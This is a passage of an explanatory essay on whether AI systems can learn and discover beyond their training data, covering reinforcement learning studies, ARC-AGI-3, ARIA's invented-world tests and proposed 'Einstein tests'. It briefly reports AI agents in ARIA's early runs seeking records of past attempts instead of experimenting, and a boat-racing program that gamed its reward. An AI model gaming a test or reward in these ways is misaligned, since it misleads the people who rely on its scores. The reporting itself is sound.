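4. **Update.** Training adjusts the network's parameters so that it would have predicted both the winner and the search's choices more accurately.

Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the update reduces this error for each position:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

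Here z is the result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's estimate of it. If the network estimated 0.6, the first term is 2.56 if the player lost and 0.16 if the player won. In the second term, p(a) is the probability the network gave to move a, and π(a) is the share of the search effort spent on that move.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network improves by learning to imitate the search, and the next search then starts from this better network, so the program keeps learning from play slightly stronger than its own.

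After playing 4.9 million games against itself over three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar network on expert human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

Go is an easy case for this method. The rules are exact, so a simulated game is as good as a real one. Each game takes very little computing, the winner is always clear, and the program always has an opponent at its own level. As in chess, the rules already determine the best moves, so AlphaGo Zero didn't learn any new fact about the world.

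Formal mathematics is similar. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. A laboratory experiment, by contrast, may give a result that no amount of calculation could have supplied.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing systems never progressed from simulators to open-ended problems with unclear goals. Language models could handle a far wider range of tasks because they learned from human text. Silver and Sutton hope to combine the two approaches by starting with a language model and letting it learn from the results of its actions.

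### Does reinforcement learning teach a language model anything new?

Language models do much better on mathematics and programming after reinforcement learning. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, they start with what they learned in pretraining, so reinforcement learning may only bring out abilities they already had.

One way to find out is to give the original model, usually called the base model, many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is:

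pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2 per cent of attempts has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a test has two such problems, and training makes the model much better at one but unable to solve the other.

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
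| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better when each model gets one attempt, and far worse when each gets 256.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than their base models when given few attempts at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in a single attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts. The researchers concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can solve.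 A model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions instead was able to exceed its old limit.

Some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 256 times would be right at least once about 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On a test easier than the AIME, the base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. Luck doesn't seem to explain most of the result. Guessing would hardly ever work in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

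The usual training method helps explain the limit. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and training rewards each attempt according to how it compares with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one attempt out of eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4, so training makes the successful approach more likely. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if all eight fail, every advantage is zero (a tiny constant is added in practice to prevent division by zero). The model then learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

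They got around this by giving the student model a few worked solutions from a teacher model before each round of reinforcement learning, for problems at or just beyond the student's limit. After three rounds, the average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the teacher may have supplied the missing ideas, so this is weak evidence that a model can find them through its own trial and error.

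Other researchers think Yue and colleagues stopped training too early. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the 2025 paper ProRL argues that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that its base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how this could happen. A model may sometimes do each part of a task correctly but almost never all of them in a row, and training on the parts can make the whole task possible.

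If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, it would complete the task less than once in a billion trillion attempts. If training raised its success on each step to 99 per cent, it would complete the task about 37 per cent of the time. The model could already do each step before this training, but it made errors too often to complete the whole task in practice.

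This example also shows why an ability shouldn't count as old just because the base model has some chance of success. A program that plays random legal moves at Go has a tiny chance of playing a perfect game, so by that standard AlphaGo Zero gained no new ability from its 4.9 million games. Yue and colleagues recognise this problem and consider only numbers of attempts that someone could actually run. Their result is a good measure of what 2025 training methods did with realistic amounts of computing, but it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning can never add an ability.

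In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained version's choice of word wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions occurred at only about 4 per cent of positions, yet they raised the success rate from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain. These results suggest that the training mostly changed a few decisions about how to proceed. But the base model wouldn't have made those decisions reliably, and using its own first choice at the same positions produced much less of the gain.

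### When the model can act more than once

In most of these experiments, the model writes a solution and then gets a score, with no chance to see what went wrong and try something else. Yue and colleagues suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might help a model go further.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in order. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model first has to find out who directed it. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base model 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and failed one that the base model solved. On mathematics problems without the tool, the two models did equally well.

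The researchers take this as evidence that training expanded what the model can do, but the difference is small. If training had no effect and each of the six questions was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22 per cent of the time. A model that can solve a question once in 100 attempts will also fail all 64 attempts about half the time, so the model may have been able to solve some of the five "new" questions before training.

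A later study has clearer results about what the models learn. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the next action of a trained model with that of its base model in identical situations. The tasks were programming and FrozenLake, a game in which a player has to cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole.

| Measure | Programming | FrozenLake |
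|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model chose the better action | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after a mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Trained model's final success after a mistake | 38.5% | 51.3% |
| Base model's final success after a mistake | 22.9% | 38.6% |

The trained model was much better at recovering from errors, but no better at choosing an action in general. One would expect a system to learn recovery by seeing the results of its actions, and polished solutions contain few examples of it. The advantage shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when the models had only a few turns, which is a serious weakness if the first mistake can't be undone.

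The dispute was still open in 2026. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the limits of base models as "largely unbreached", partly because a model learns only from its own attempts and rewards are rare. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, but may add new behaviour near the limit of its abilities. This conclusion fits the evidence best, and it allows for large gains over time, since each new ability extends that limit.

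### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

A system can also learn by acting after its training has ended. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small games on a coloured grid. The system gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying actions and watching the grid change. Suppose the arrow keys move a blue block and a certain tile turns the block red. The system might have to work out that a door opens only for red blocks. The score depends on how efficiently the system acts compared with people, who can solve all the games.

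ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), in its April revision, reports that the best score of any leading model was 0.50 per cent when the test came out in March. In September, ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent with the standard harness. The model's score rose to 99.9 per cent with a harness that keeps its reasoning between requests and uses OpenAI's own features for managing its input.

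Both of Astra's scores come from the same model with the same parameters, so the 37-percentage-point gap comes from the harness, the software around the model. A system that keeps its observations but loses its earlier reasoning may have to work out the same rule again. Astra could evidently work out the rules of most of the games, but it relied on the harness to retain them.

The fairest comparison with March is the score of 62.7 per cent, because the earlier models might also have done better with software designed for them. Even so, this is a huge improvement in six months. But developers had time to train their models on similar games, which wouldn't reveal the rules of the hidden games but would make those games more familiar.

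Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a system playing these games isn't given the rules in advance, so it has to learn from what it observes. But the games still have exact rules and clear goals, and each action takes almost no resources.

### Discovering the laws of invented worlds

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, designed a test that looks more like science. Its staff had often heard that a model will never find new knowledge, however many instruments it has, because it can only rearrange rules it has already seen. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe Albert, a system they built to test this claim.

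They created five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five laws, which differ completely from those on Earth, so knowledge of real science can mislead a model. ARIA has kept the laws secret so that future models don't learn them in training. Each world has three to six simulated instruments that act on things, measure them or do both.

Albert uses one language model in five roles. An Explorer makes the first observations. A Theorist then proposes several hypotheses and experiments to test them, a Director chooses one, and a Technician carries out the experiment. These three repeat these steps until the Director decides that the theory is complete or 24 hours have passed. If the records grow too long for the model's input, a Chronicler summarises them.

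Each model had three runs in each world, and only the best run counted. Other models compared the submitted theory with the real laws, and people checked many of the results. A law had to be completely right to get credit, but models were not penalized for submitting false ones.

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All 5 laws | 2 laws |
| Cause and effect | All but 1 | All |
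| Ecology | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Physics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Genetics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |

No model found all the laws in ecology, physics or genetics. If each of the five worlds has five laws, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25. The scores rose considerably over the six months before the report.

The scoring makes the models look better than they would in a real laboratory. A system that finds all five laws in one run out of four has a 58 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three runs. A theory with three correct laws and ten false ones scores the same as one with just the three correct laws. A scientist who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which run was the best or which laws to believe.

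Even so, GPT-5.5's result in chemistry refutes the strong version of the claim that ARIA wanted to test. The laws weren't in the training data, and the model found them by choosing experiments and reading the results. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the instruments supplied information that the training text lacked.

A weaker version of the claim may still be true. People had designed the instruments and told the model that there were laws to find, and it may have been able to state every law in familiar terms. Rowstron and Chadha mention the criticism that models can't invent new categories or hypotheses that go "against the canon", and say they don't know whether it is right. They also worry that if models helped design the worlds, this may have made the worlds easier for models.

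In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments. Reading old records is sensible in a real laboratory, but it would have ruined this test, so ARIA blocked access to them.

### Learning that lasts

Astra in its games and the models in Albert used only in-context learning, which is temporary and doesn't change a model's parameters. Silver and Sutton count in-context learning as a way of learning from experience, but they want agents that keep learning for years.

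A harness can partly make up for this by saving notes. ARIA tested this in a second task, where the system had to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients. Measurements were noisy, and the system lost points for every experiment after the first 15. In some versions, it could pass on general advice to later runs, such as to repeat a promising measurement in case it was a fluke, but not specific recipes. Neither these notes nor the ability to write computer programs reliably improved the scores. GPT-5.4 ran about 22 experiments on average when it had both, compared with about 35 when it could write programs but had no notes.

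Notes work well for facts and simple advice, but less well for skills that take practice. A piano teacher can write down everything she knows about playing scales, but her student still has to practise.

Continual learning would store the results of practice in the model itself. The main obstacle is that new learning can overwrite old learning. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly forgot the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same parameters store many things, so a change that helps with one can damage another.

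Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, or by limiting changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks, but neither method fully solves the problem. In 2025 researchers at MIT built SEAL, in which a language model writes notes about a new passage and then trains on them. The model answered 47 per cent of questions about the passages correctly without seeing them again, compared with 33.5 per cent when it had trained on the passages alone. But as it trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

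For now, lasting learning mostly happens when a developer trains a new model on records of what earlier ones did. The developer's models therefore learn from experience as a group, but slowly, and only from the records that people choose to include.

The lack of continual learning matters more for some definitions of AGI than for others. A system without it loses marks on the test from Hendrycks and colleagues, but might still meet OpenAI's definition if it has good enough notes.

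### Slow experiments and bad rewards

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, but most real experiments are much slower. If each game had been a laboratory experiment that took a day, 100 laboratories working in parallel would have needed about 134 years to finish them all. Silver and Sutton accept that drug trials will still take time, even if AI designs the drugs. A system that learns from physical experiments therefore has to learn far more from each one than AlphaGo Zero learned from a game.

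The reward may also measure the wrong thing. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. The reward was based entirely on what happened in the game, but it didn't reflect what the developers wanted.

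*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding a language model only for a correct final answer doesn't ensure that a reader can check the reasoning, or that the reasoning had any effect on the answer. A proof checker solves part of this problem in mathematics, but most subjects have no equivalent tool.

Silver and Sutton suggest letting users correct the reward. If someone asks for help getting fit, for example, the system could combine measurements of her heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward, and change the combination when she is dissatisfied. This would catch many mistakes that users notice. But it brings back some of the human judgement that Silver and Sutton wanted to avoid, and it won't catch harm that appears only years later.

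Developers can avoid slow experiments by using a simulation, but then the system may learn things that are true only in the simulation. A simulated robot may learn a grip that fails on a real object because real rubber is more slippery than the simulated kind. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube in simulations that kept changing the cube's size, the friction and many other details, so that the real world would look like one more variation. The hand then worked with a real cube, but it solved the hardest scrambles only about 20 per cent of the time. (A conventional program worked out which faces to turn.)

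### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun thinks a machine should learn its own simulation. He calls this a world model, and he left Meta to found a company that builds them. A world model predicts what will happen next if the system takes a certain action:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

Here s(t) describes the situation at time t, a(t) is the action, and f is the world model. To plan, the system tries different series of actions inside the model and picks the one whose predicted results best match its goal. A robot could learn from its predictions, without breaking any cups, that a cup pushed past the edge of the table will fall.

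LeCun argues that language models lack a good model of the physical world because text describes so little of it. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes of data through her eyes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. That figure overstates how much new information she receives, because most of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment earlier. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason without this visual data. Still, the comparison shows that a system that learns only from text misses a huge source of data.

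He also thinks that a world model shouldn't try to predict everything. People can walk past a tree without predicting how each leaf will move in the wind, which nobody can do. His designs therefore turn each video frame into a summary and predict the next frame's summary instead of every pixel. The training has to prevent the model from giving every frame the same summary, because then every prediction would be correct without the model learning anything.

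Meta tested this approach in 2025 with a model, V-JEPA 2, that learned from over a million hours of video and then from only 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it planned how to pick up and move unfamiliar objects, succeeding 65 to 80 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that learning from video can greatly reduce the amount of acting a system needs, though moving objects around a table is a small part of what people can do.

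LeCun agrees with Silver and Sutton that systems should predict the results of their actions, but they differ on where most of the learning comes from. LeCun once compared intelligence to a cake, with learning from unlabelled data as the cake itself and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. Silver and Sutton expect experience to become the main source of data.

Language models may already have partial world models. The chess models trained only on written records of games could hardly have played so well without tracking the pieces in some form. But the model that predicted the paths of planets did so without learning Newton's law, and both language models and models trained on video can likewise predict well without learning the underlying rules. A video model's mistakes may only show when the system does something that never happened in the videos.

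Planning makes such mistakes more likely to matter, because a search for the best plan tends to favor plans whose results the world model overestimates. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can balance a plate on one finger, the robot may plan to clear a table by carrying a plate on each finger. When it tries this and the plates fall, it can use the result to correct its model. More planning with the uncorrected model would only have produced more plans that relied on the same mistake.

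## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

Some disagreements between sceptics and defenders of AGI would remain whatever experiments showed. Hendrycks and OpenAI could agree on every test result for GPT-6 Astra and still disagree about whether it is general, because they judge generality by different tasks. Feser thinks that no performance can prove understanding, so he could still call a machine that unified physics an excellent imitation.

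Whether training data limit what a system can discover is an empirical question. The mathematical proofs of 2026 and GPT-5.5's results in an invented chemistry have already refuted the strongest version of the claim that they do, but a narrower version survives. Perhaps models can use concepts people have supplied to answer questions people have posed, but can't invent a new framework the way Newton did. To test this, researchers need a framework that is absent from the training data but that someone could work out from what the data contain.

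### The Einstein test

Great discoveries of the past meet both conditions if the training data stop early enough. David Benrimoh of McGill University, the computer scientist David Harel and three colleagues therefore want to give an AI system what scientists knew just before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery too. Their procedure, from May 2026, goes like this:

1. The developers hand over the system's design and training procedure.
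2. A committee of experts picks a discovery, collects what people knew before it, and removes anything that contains later knowledge. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test, but it gets no other outside knowledge.
3. The testers describe problems that puzzled scientists at the time, without hinting at which facts turned out to matter.
4. The system can ask for experimental results. A human team supplies them if scientists of the period had them or could have obtained them. Otherwise the team replies that the experiment wasn't feasible, and the system can design another, which the team has to carry out.
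5. When the system presents an answer or gives up, the experts check the answer formally and compare it with the real discovery. It passes if it is equivalent or better.

A pass would show that a machine can do what a scientist with a library and a laboratory once did, but because of the fourth step, it wouldn't show that text alone is enough.

The third step is harder than it sounds. For special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and steady motion, the five researchers suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody had observed time dilation in 1905, and it is a consequence of the theory, so asking about it would give away part of the answer.

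The comparison in the last step can also go wrong. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it get shorter:

length in motion = length at rest × √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. The Earth moves at about 30 kilometres a second, so a ten-metre apparatus would shrink by about 50 nanometres. By 1904 Lorentz had essentially the same equations that Einstein derived a year later. But Einstein dropped the ether and the idea that everyone shares the same time. If we graded the two men only on their equations, they would get the same mark, and we would miss Einstein's change of framework.

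The test would also fail some good physicists. In 1913 Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity. It predicted that gravity doesn't bend light, and nobody showed this was wrong until the eclipse of 1919. A system that came up with Nordström's theory would fail the test even though it had done real physics.

Hassabis proposed his own version in February 2026. He would train a system on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it produced general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) reports that he would count success as AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports that he thinks current systems don't generate hypotheses of this calibre.

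Elon Musk objected that such a feat would show superintelligence rather than AGI, according to NewsNowGr's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. *The Einstein Test* (2025), an earlier version of the five researchers' proposal, also presented it as a test of superintelligence. Musk has a point, since hardly any human could pass. Passing wouldn't prove breadth either, because a program could be brilliant at physics but unable to plan a birthday party. The proposal is therefore a better test of the supposed ceiling than of AGI.

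The choice of 1911 also makes Hassabis's version easier than it looks. In 1907 Einstein published one of the central ideas of general relativity, that someone in a small sealed box can't tell whether gravity is pulling her down or a rocket is accelerating the box upwards. A model trained on everything up to 1911 would have this idea in its training data. It would still have to work out curved space and the final equations, which took Einstein until 1915. But to test whether a machine could have come up with the 1907 idea on its own, the data should stop in 1906.

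### Models trained on old text

A few people have built models that could be used in such a test. Michael Hla trained one with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. When he questioned it about physics, its answers described light as consisting of definite quantities of energy and suggested that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, two ideas for which Einstein became famous. But Hla concluded that the model was too small to reason properly.

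A sentence that resembles a discovery can come from somewhere else. Newton thought that light was made of particles, and plenty of 19th-century books say so. Einstein's version of 1905 gave each quantity of light an energy proportional to its frequency:

E = h × f

Here h is a fixed number, known as Planck's constant. Einstein used this to predict that when light knocks electrons out of a metal, their maximum energy rises in a straight line with the light's frequency. Researchers could check whether a model had grasped the idea by asking what should happen if the light gets brighter but keeps the same colour. (More electrons come out, but each has no more energy than before.)

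*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. General relativity was well known by then, so Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test, but it could be tested on later inventions and ideas. The researchers mention the helicopter and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

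So far they have run an easier test, of whether models trained on pre-1931 text can write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. They gave the models a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. One example function encoded a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

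That is one character, but Talkie had to pick the right one, and no text from before 1931 explains Python. The examples in the prompt supplied the missing information. Larger models did slightly better, but all did far worse than models of the same design trained on web pages, which include a lot of code.

### Leaks and hints

An earlier, smaller version of Talkie could state that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933, and the larger one can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later text can get into the training data through a book with the wrong date in its catalogue entry, or an old book with a modern introduction. Even a very good filter may not be enough. If it left one later token in every million, a collection of 22 billion tokens would contain 22,000 tokens of later text, enough for a decent introduction to relativity.

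*A Language Model from 1913* checks for leaks in several historical models, using 2,344 events from between 1700 and 2025. In one check, a model answers questions about the events. In the other, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how much a description of each event surprises the model:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length in bytes

If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2^(−100), its surprise is 1 bit per byte. Surprise rose around each model's cut-off, as it should if the training data contains nothing about later events. But an average over thousands of events could still rise this way even if the training data included one leaked chapter on Einstein.

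Training can also leak modern knowledge into a model without exposing it to modern text. Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score Talkie's answers while they trained it to follow instructions. After this training, one early version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites. If a modern model scored answers about gravity in the same way, it could give higher scores to answers that sounded like Einstein, and the old model would learn relativity from those scores.

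The people who run the test can give hints too. Someone who asks a model what a man would feel inside a falling elevator has already done much of Einstein's work. A researcher who reads 1,000 answers and publishes the one most like relativity also helps, because choosing one answer out of 1,000 supplies about 10 bits of information. A fair report would include all the answers, and someone who didn't know which theory was right would choose among them.

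### Why a small model's failure shows little

There isn't much old text. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many as Hla had. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. They estimate that this is enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. ChatGPT didn't make any great discoveries in physics, even though its training data included modern textbooks.

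The text also contains many errors, because computers have to transcribe it from scans. In one experiment, a model trained on raw scanned text learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on the same text typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

Language is another problem for a test based on general relativity. Talkie was trained mostly on English text, while Einstein published in German. Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita set out the mathematics he needed for curved space in a 1900 paper written in French.

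How much a failure shows depends on how likely it was under each view:

odds of a ceiling after the test = odds before × P(failure | ceiling) / P(failure | no ceiling)

Suppose someone starts out thinking that a ceiling is as likely as not. A model of Hla's size is certain to fail the Einstein test if there is a ceiling, but a model that small might still fail 99 per cent of the time if there isn't. Its failure would then raise the probability of a ceiling from 50 per cent to only 50.3 per cent. But if a model as capable as Astra would pass half the time without a ceiling, one failure would raise the probability from 50 per cent to 67 per cent, and failures on five unrelated discoveries would raise it to 97 per cent.

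### Testing a large model

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that asking a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier, though easier, doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. The problem is worst when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrite well-known scientific advances as puzzles without the field's technical terms, and ask models to work out the solution. This prevents a model from relying on familiar words, but it may still recognise the structure of the problem.

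Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing models on a discovery so recent that they can't have read about it. Researchers can then use the largest models, and scientists publish new results every day. In 2025, for example, a Google system proposed an explanation of how certain genes move between bacteria. José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues had reached the same explanation but hadn't published it. However, an earlier paper by the group contained a key part of the answer, so researchers using this method still have to search carefully for published clues. They also can't test whenever they want for a discovery as large as the theory of relativity, because discoveries of that size may be decades apart.

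Invented worlds like those of ARIA's Albert avoid the problem, but a model may already have all the concepts it needs to describe them.

### Did relativity need something language models lack?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks he knows how the Einstein test would turn out for a language model. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Peirce's own example was a bag of beans:

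| Inference | What someone starts with | What she concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans came from this bag. | These beans are white. |
| Induction | These beans came from this bag. These beans are white. | All the beans in this bag are white. |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are white. | These beans came from this bag. |

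Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. Abduction is a guess at an explanation, and in science the guess may be a completely new rule. Zahavy's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Einstein couldn't have reached general relativity by induction, because Newton's theory already fitted almost all the data.
2. He couldn't have deduced its axioms, because deduction has to start from axioms.
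3. So he needed abduction, and he did it by imagining what a falling person would feel.
4. A language model can't simulate such an experience.
5. So it can't make this kind of discovery.

Mercury's orbit was the only known exception to Newton's theory. Its closest point to the Sun shifts 43 arcseconds, or about an eightieth of a degree, more each century than the theory predicts. Astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a machine trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct.

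This is a good argument against learning by prediction alone, and it fits the experiment in which a model predicted planetary orbits without finding Newton's law. But the data did more for Einstein than the first premise suggests. Zahavy himself notes that the 1913 draft of the theory got Mercury wrong, which counted against it. In November 1915 Einstein calculated the extra movement from his new equations:

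advance per orbit = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the constant from Newton's law, M is the Sun's mass, a is half the longest diameter of Mercury's orbit, and e measures how stretched the orbit is. The result is about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds. Nothing in the formula can be adjusted to fit the observed value.

Another clue came from experiments that had already shown, to about one part in a billion, that an object's resistance to being pushed matches the strength of gravity's pull on it. This is why a hammer and a feather fall together in a vacuum. Newton's theory includes this match but doesn't explain it. Because the match caused no prediction errors, a learner that only reduces errors would ignore it, but one that looked for unexplained coincidences would have had one to investigate.

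The second premise is true, but people can search for axioms. Zahavy accepts that an AI could notice that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, clashes with the newer theories of fields. He also thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, of which he lists seven. If a model drew up 40 candidate principles, including those seven, there would be about 18.6 million ways to choose seven. That isn't many for a computer if it can quickly reject combinations that contradict themselves or the evidence. The difficulty is getting the right principles onto the list.

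Zahavy thinks a body helps here. The Decoder reports that he accepts that language models can do ordinary abduction, as when a doctor matches symptoms to a known disease. He thinks they lack "manipulative abduction", which means inventing a cause that no existing text describes. Einstein said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, and he called the idea of a man falling from a roof the happiest thought of his life.

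But Einstein's route may not be the only one. In the 1960s Richard Feynman derived the equations of general relativity by treating gravity as a field carried by particles, without using Einstein's thought experiment about a man falling off a roof. His derivation shows that someone can reach the theory through mathematics that has little to do with bodily sensation, although it doesn't prove that he would have found the equations if he hadn't already known them. Zahavy concedes that discoveries in mathematics may need a different kind of simulation.

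Text also contains many descriptions of falling. In an 1870 novel, Jules Verne described travellers floating inside their spacecraft, although he wrongly thought this would happen only where the pulls of the Earth and the Moon cancel out. Many current models also learn from images or can write and run a physics simulation. Zahavy himself proposes a world model in which a system can act, for example by cutting the elevator's cable to see what happens. So his argument applies at most to models that have only text, and even for them it shows a difficulty rather than the structural impossibility he claims.

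Hassabis's test wouldn't decide between the two views. If a model trained on data up to 1911 produced general relativity, Zahavy could reply that that data included Einstein's own papers on the equivalence of gravity and acceleration.

### Choosing the right question

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) agree that AI hasn't produced a theory like Einstein's, but they don't think it lacks creativity. They sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories. Category A covers new solutions and predictions, such as the protein shapes predicted by DeepMind's AlphaFold. Category B covers new equations, such as a formula for the concentration of dark matter that a program found in 2020s data. Category C covers new principles and mathematical frameworks, such as calculus or general relativity. They find AI discoveries in Categories A and B but none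 in Category C.

They argue that a computer can easily generate new ideas, and that the hard part is judging which of them deserve years of work. Good physicists have a feeling for this but rarely write it down, so models have little to learn it from. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* quotes the physicist Suvrat Raju, who similarly complains that current models lack scientific taste.

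This explanation fits the results better than a general lack of creativity. An OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and in some cases where it disagreed with the experts, the experts found mistakes in their own solutions. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers that physics tests had marked as wrong and found physics errors in only 12, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult, but he isn't sure that it can take something confusing and work out what the problem is.

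Anthropic (2026) describes the same division of labour in a physics result that OpenAI announced in February. People identified the problem, and the model simplified and generalised a complicated formula.

Human taste is an unreliable standard, though. Max Planck, one of the best physicists of his time, reportedly advised Einstein against working on general relativity. Shalyt and colleagues want AI to estimate an idea's likely value relative to the effort it takes, but they also want it to pursue unpopular ideas for years. In 1913, an estimate based on expert opinion might have been too low to justify Einstein's continuing. A laboratory could use many copies of a model to pursue different unlikely ideas, which would make good taste less important where checking ideas takes few resources.

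An AI system might also fail to find a new theory because no simple theories of physics remain, or because people can't build the experiments to test them. Shalyt and colleagues therefore recommend both historical tests and tests in invented worlds. If a system did well on these but never found a new theory of the real world, the cause might be these limits in physics rather than a limit of the AI.

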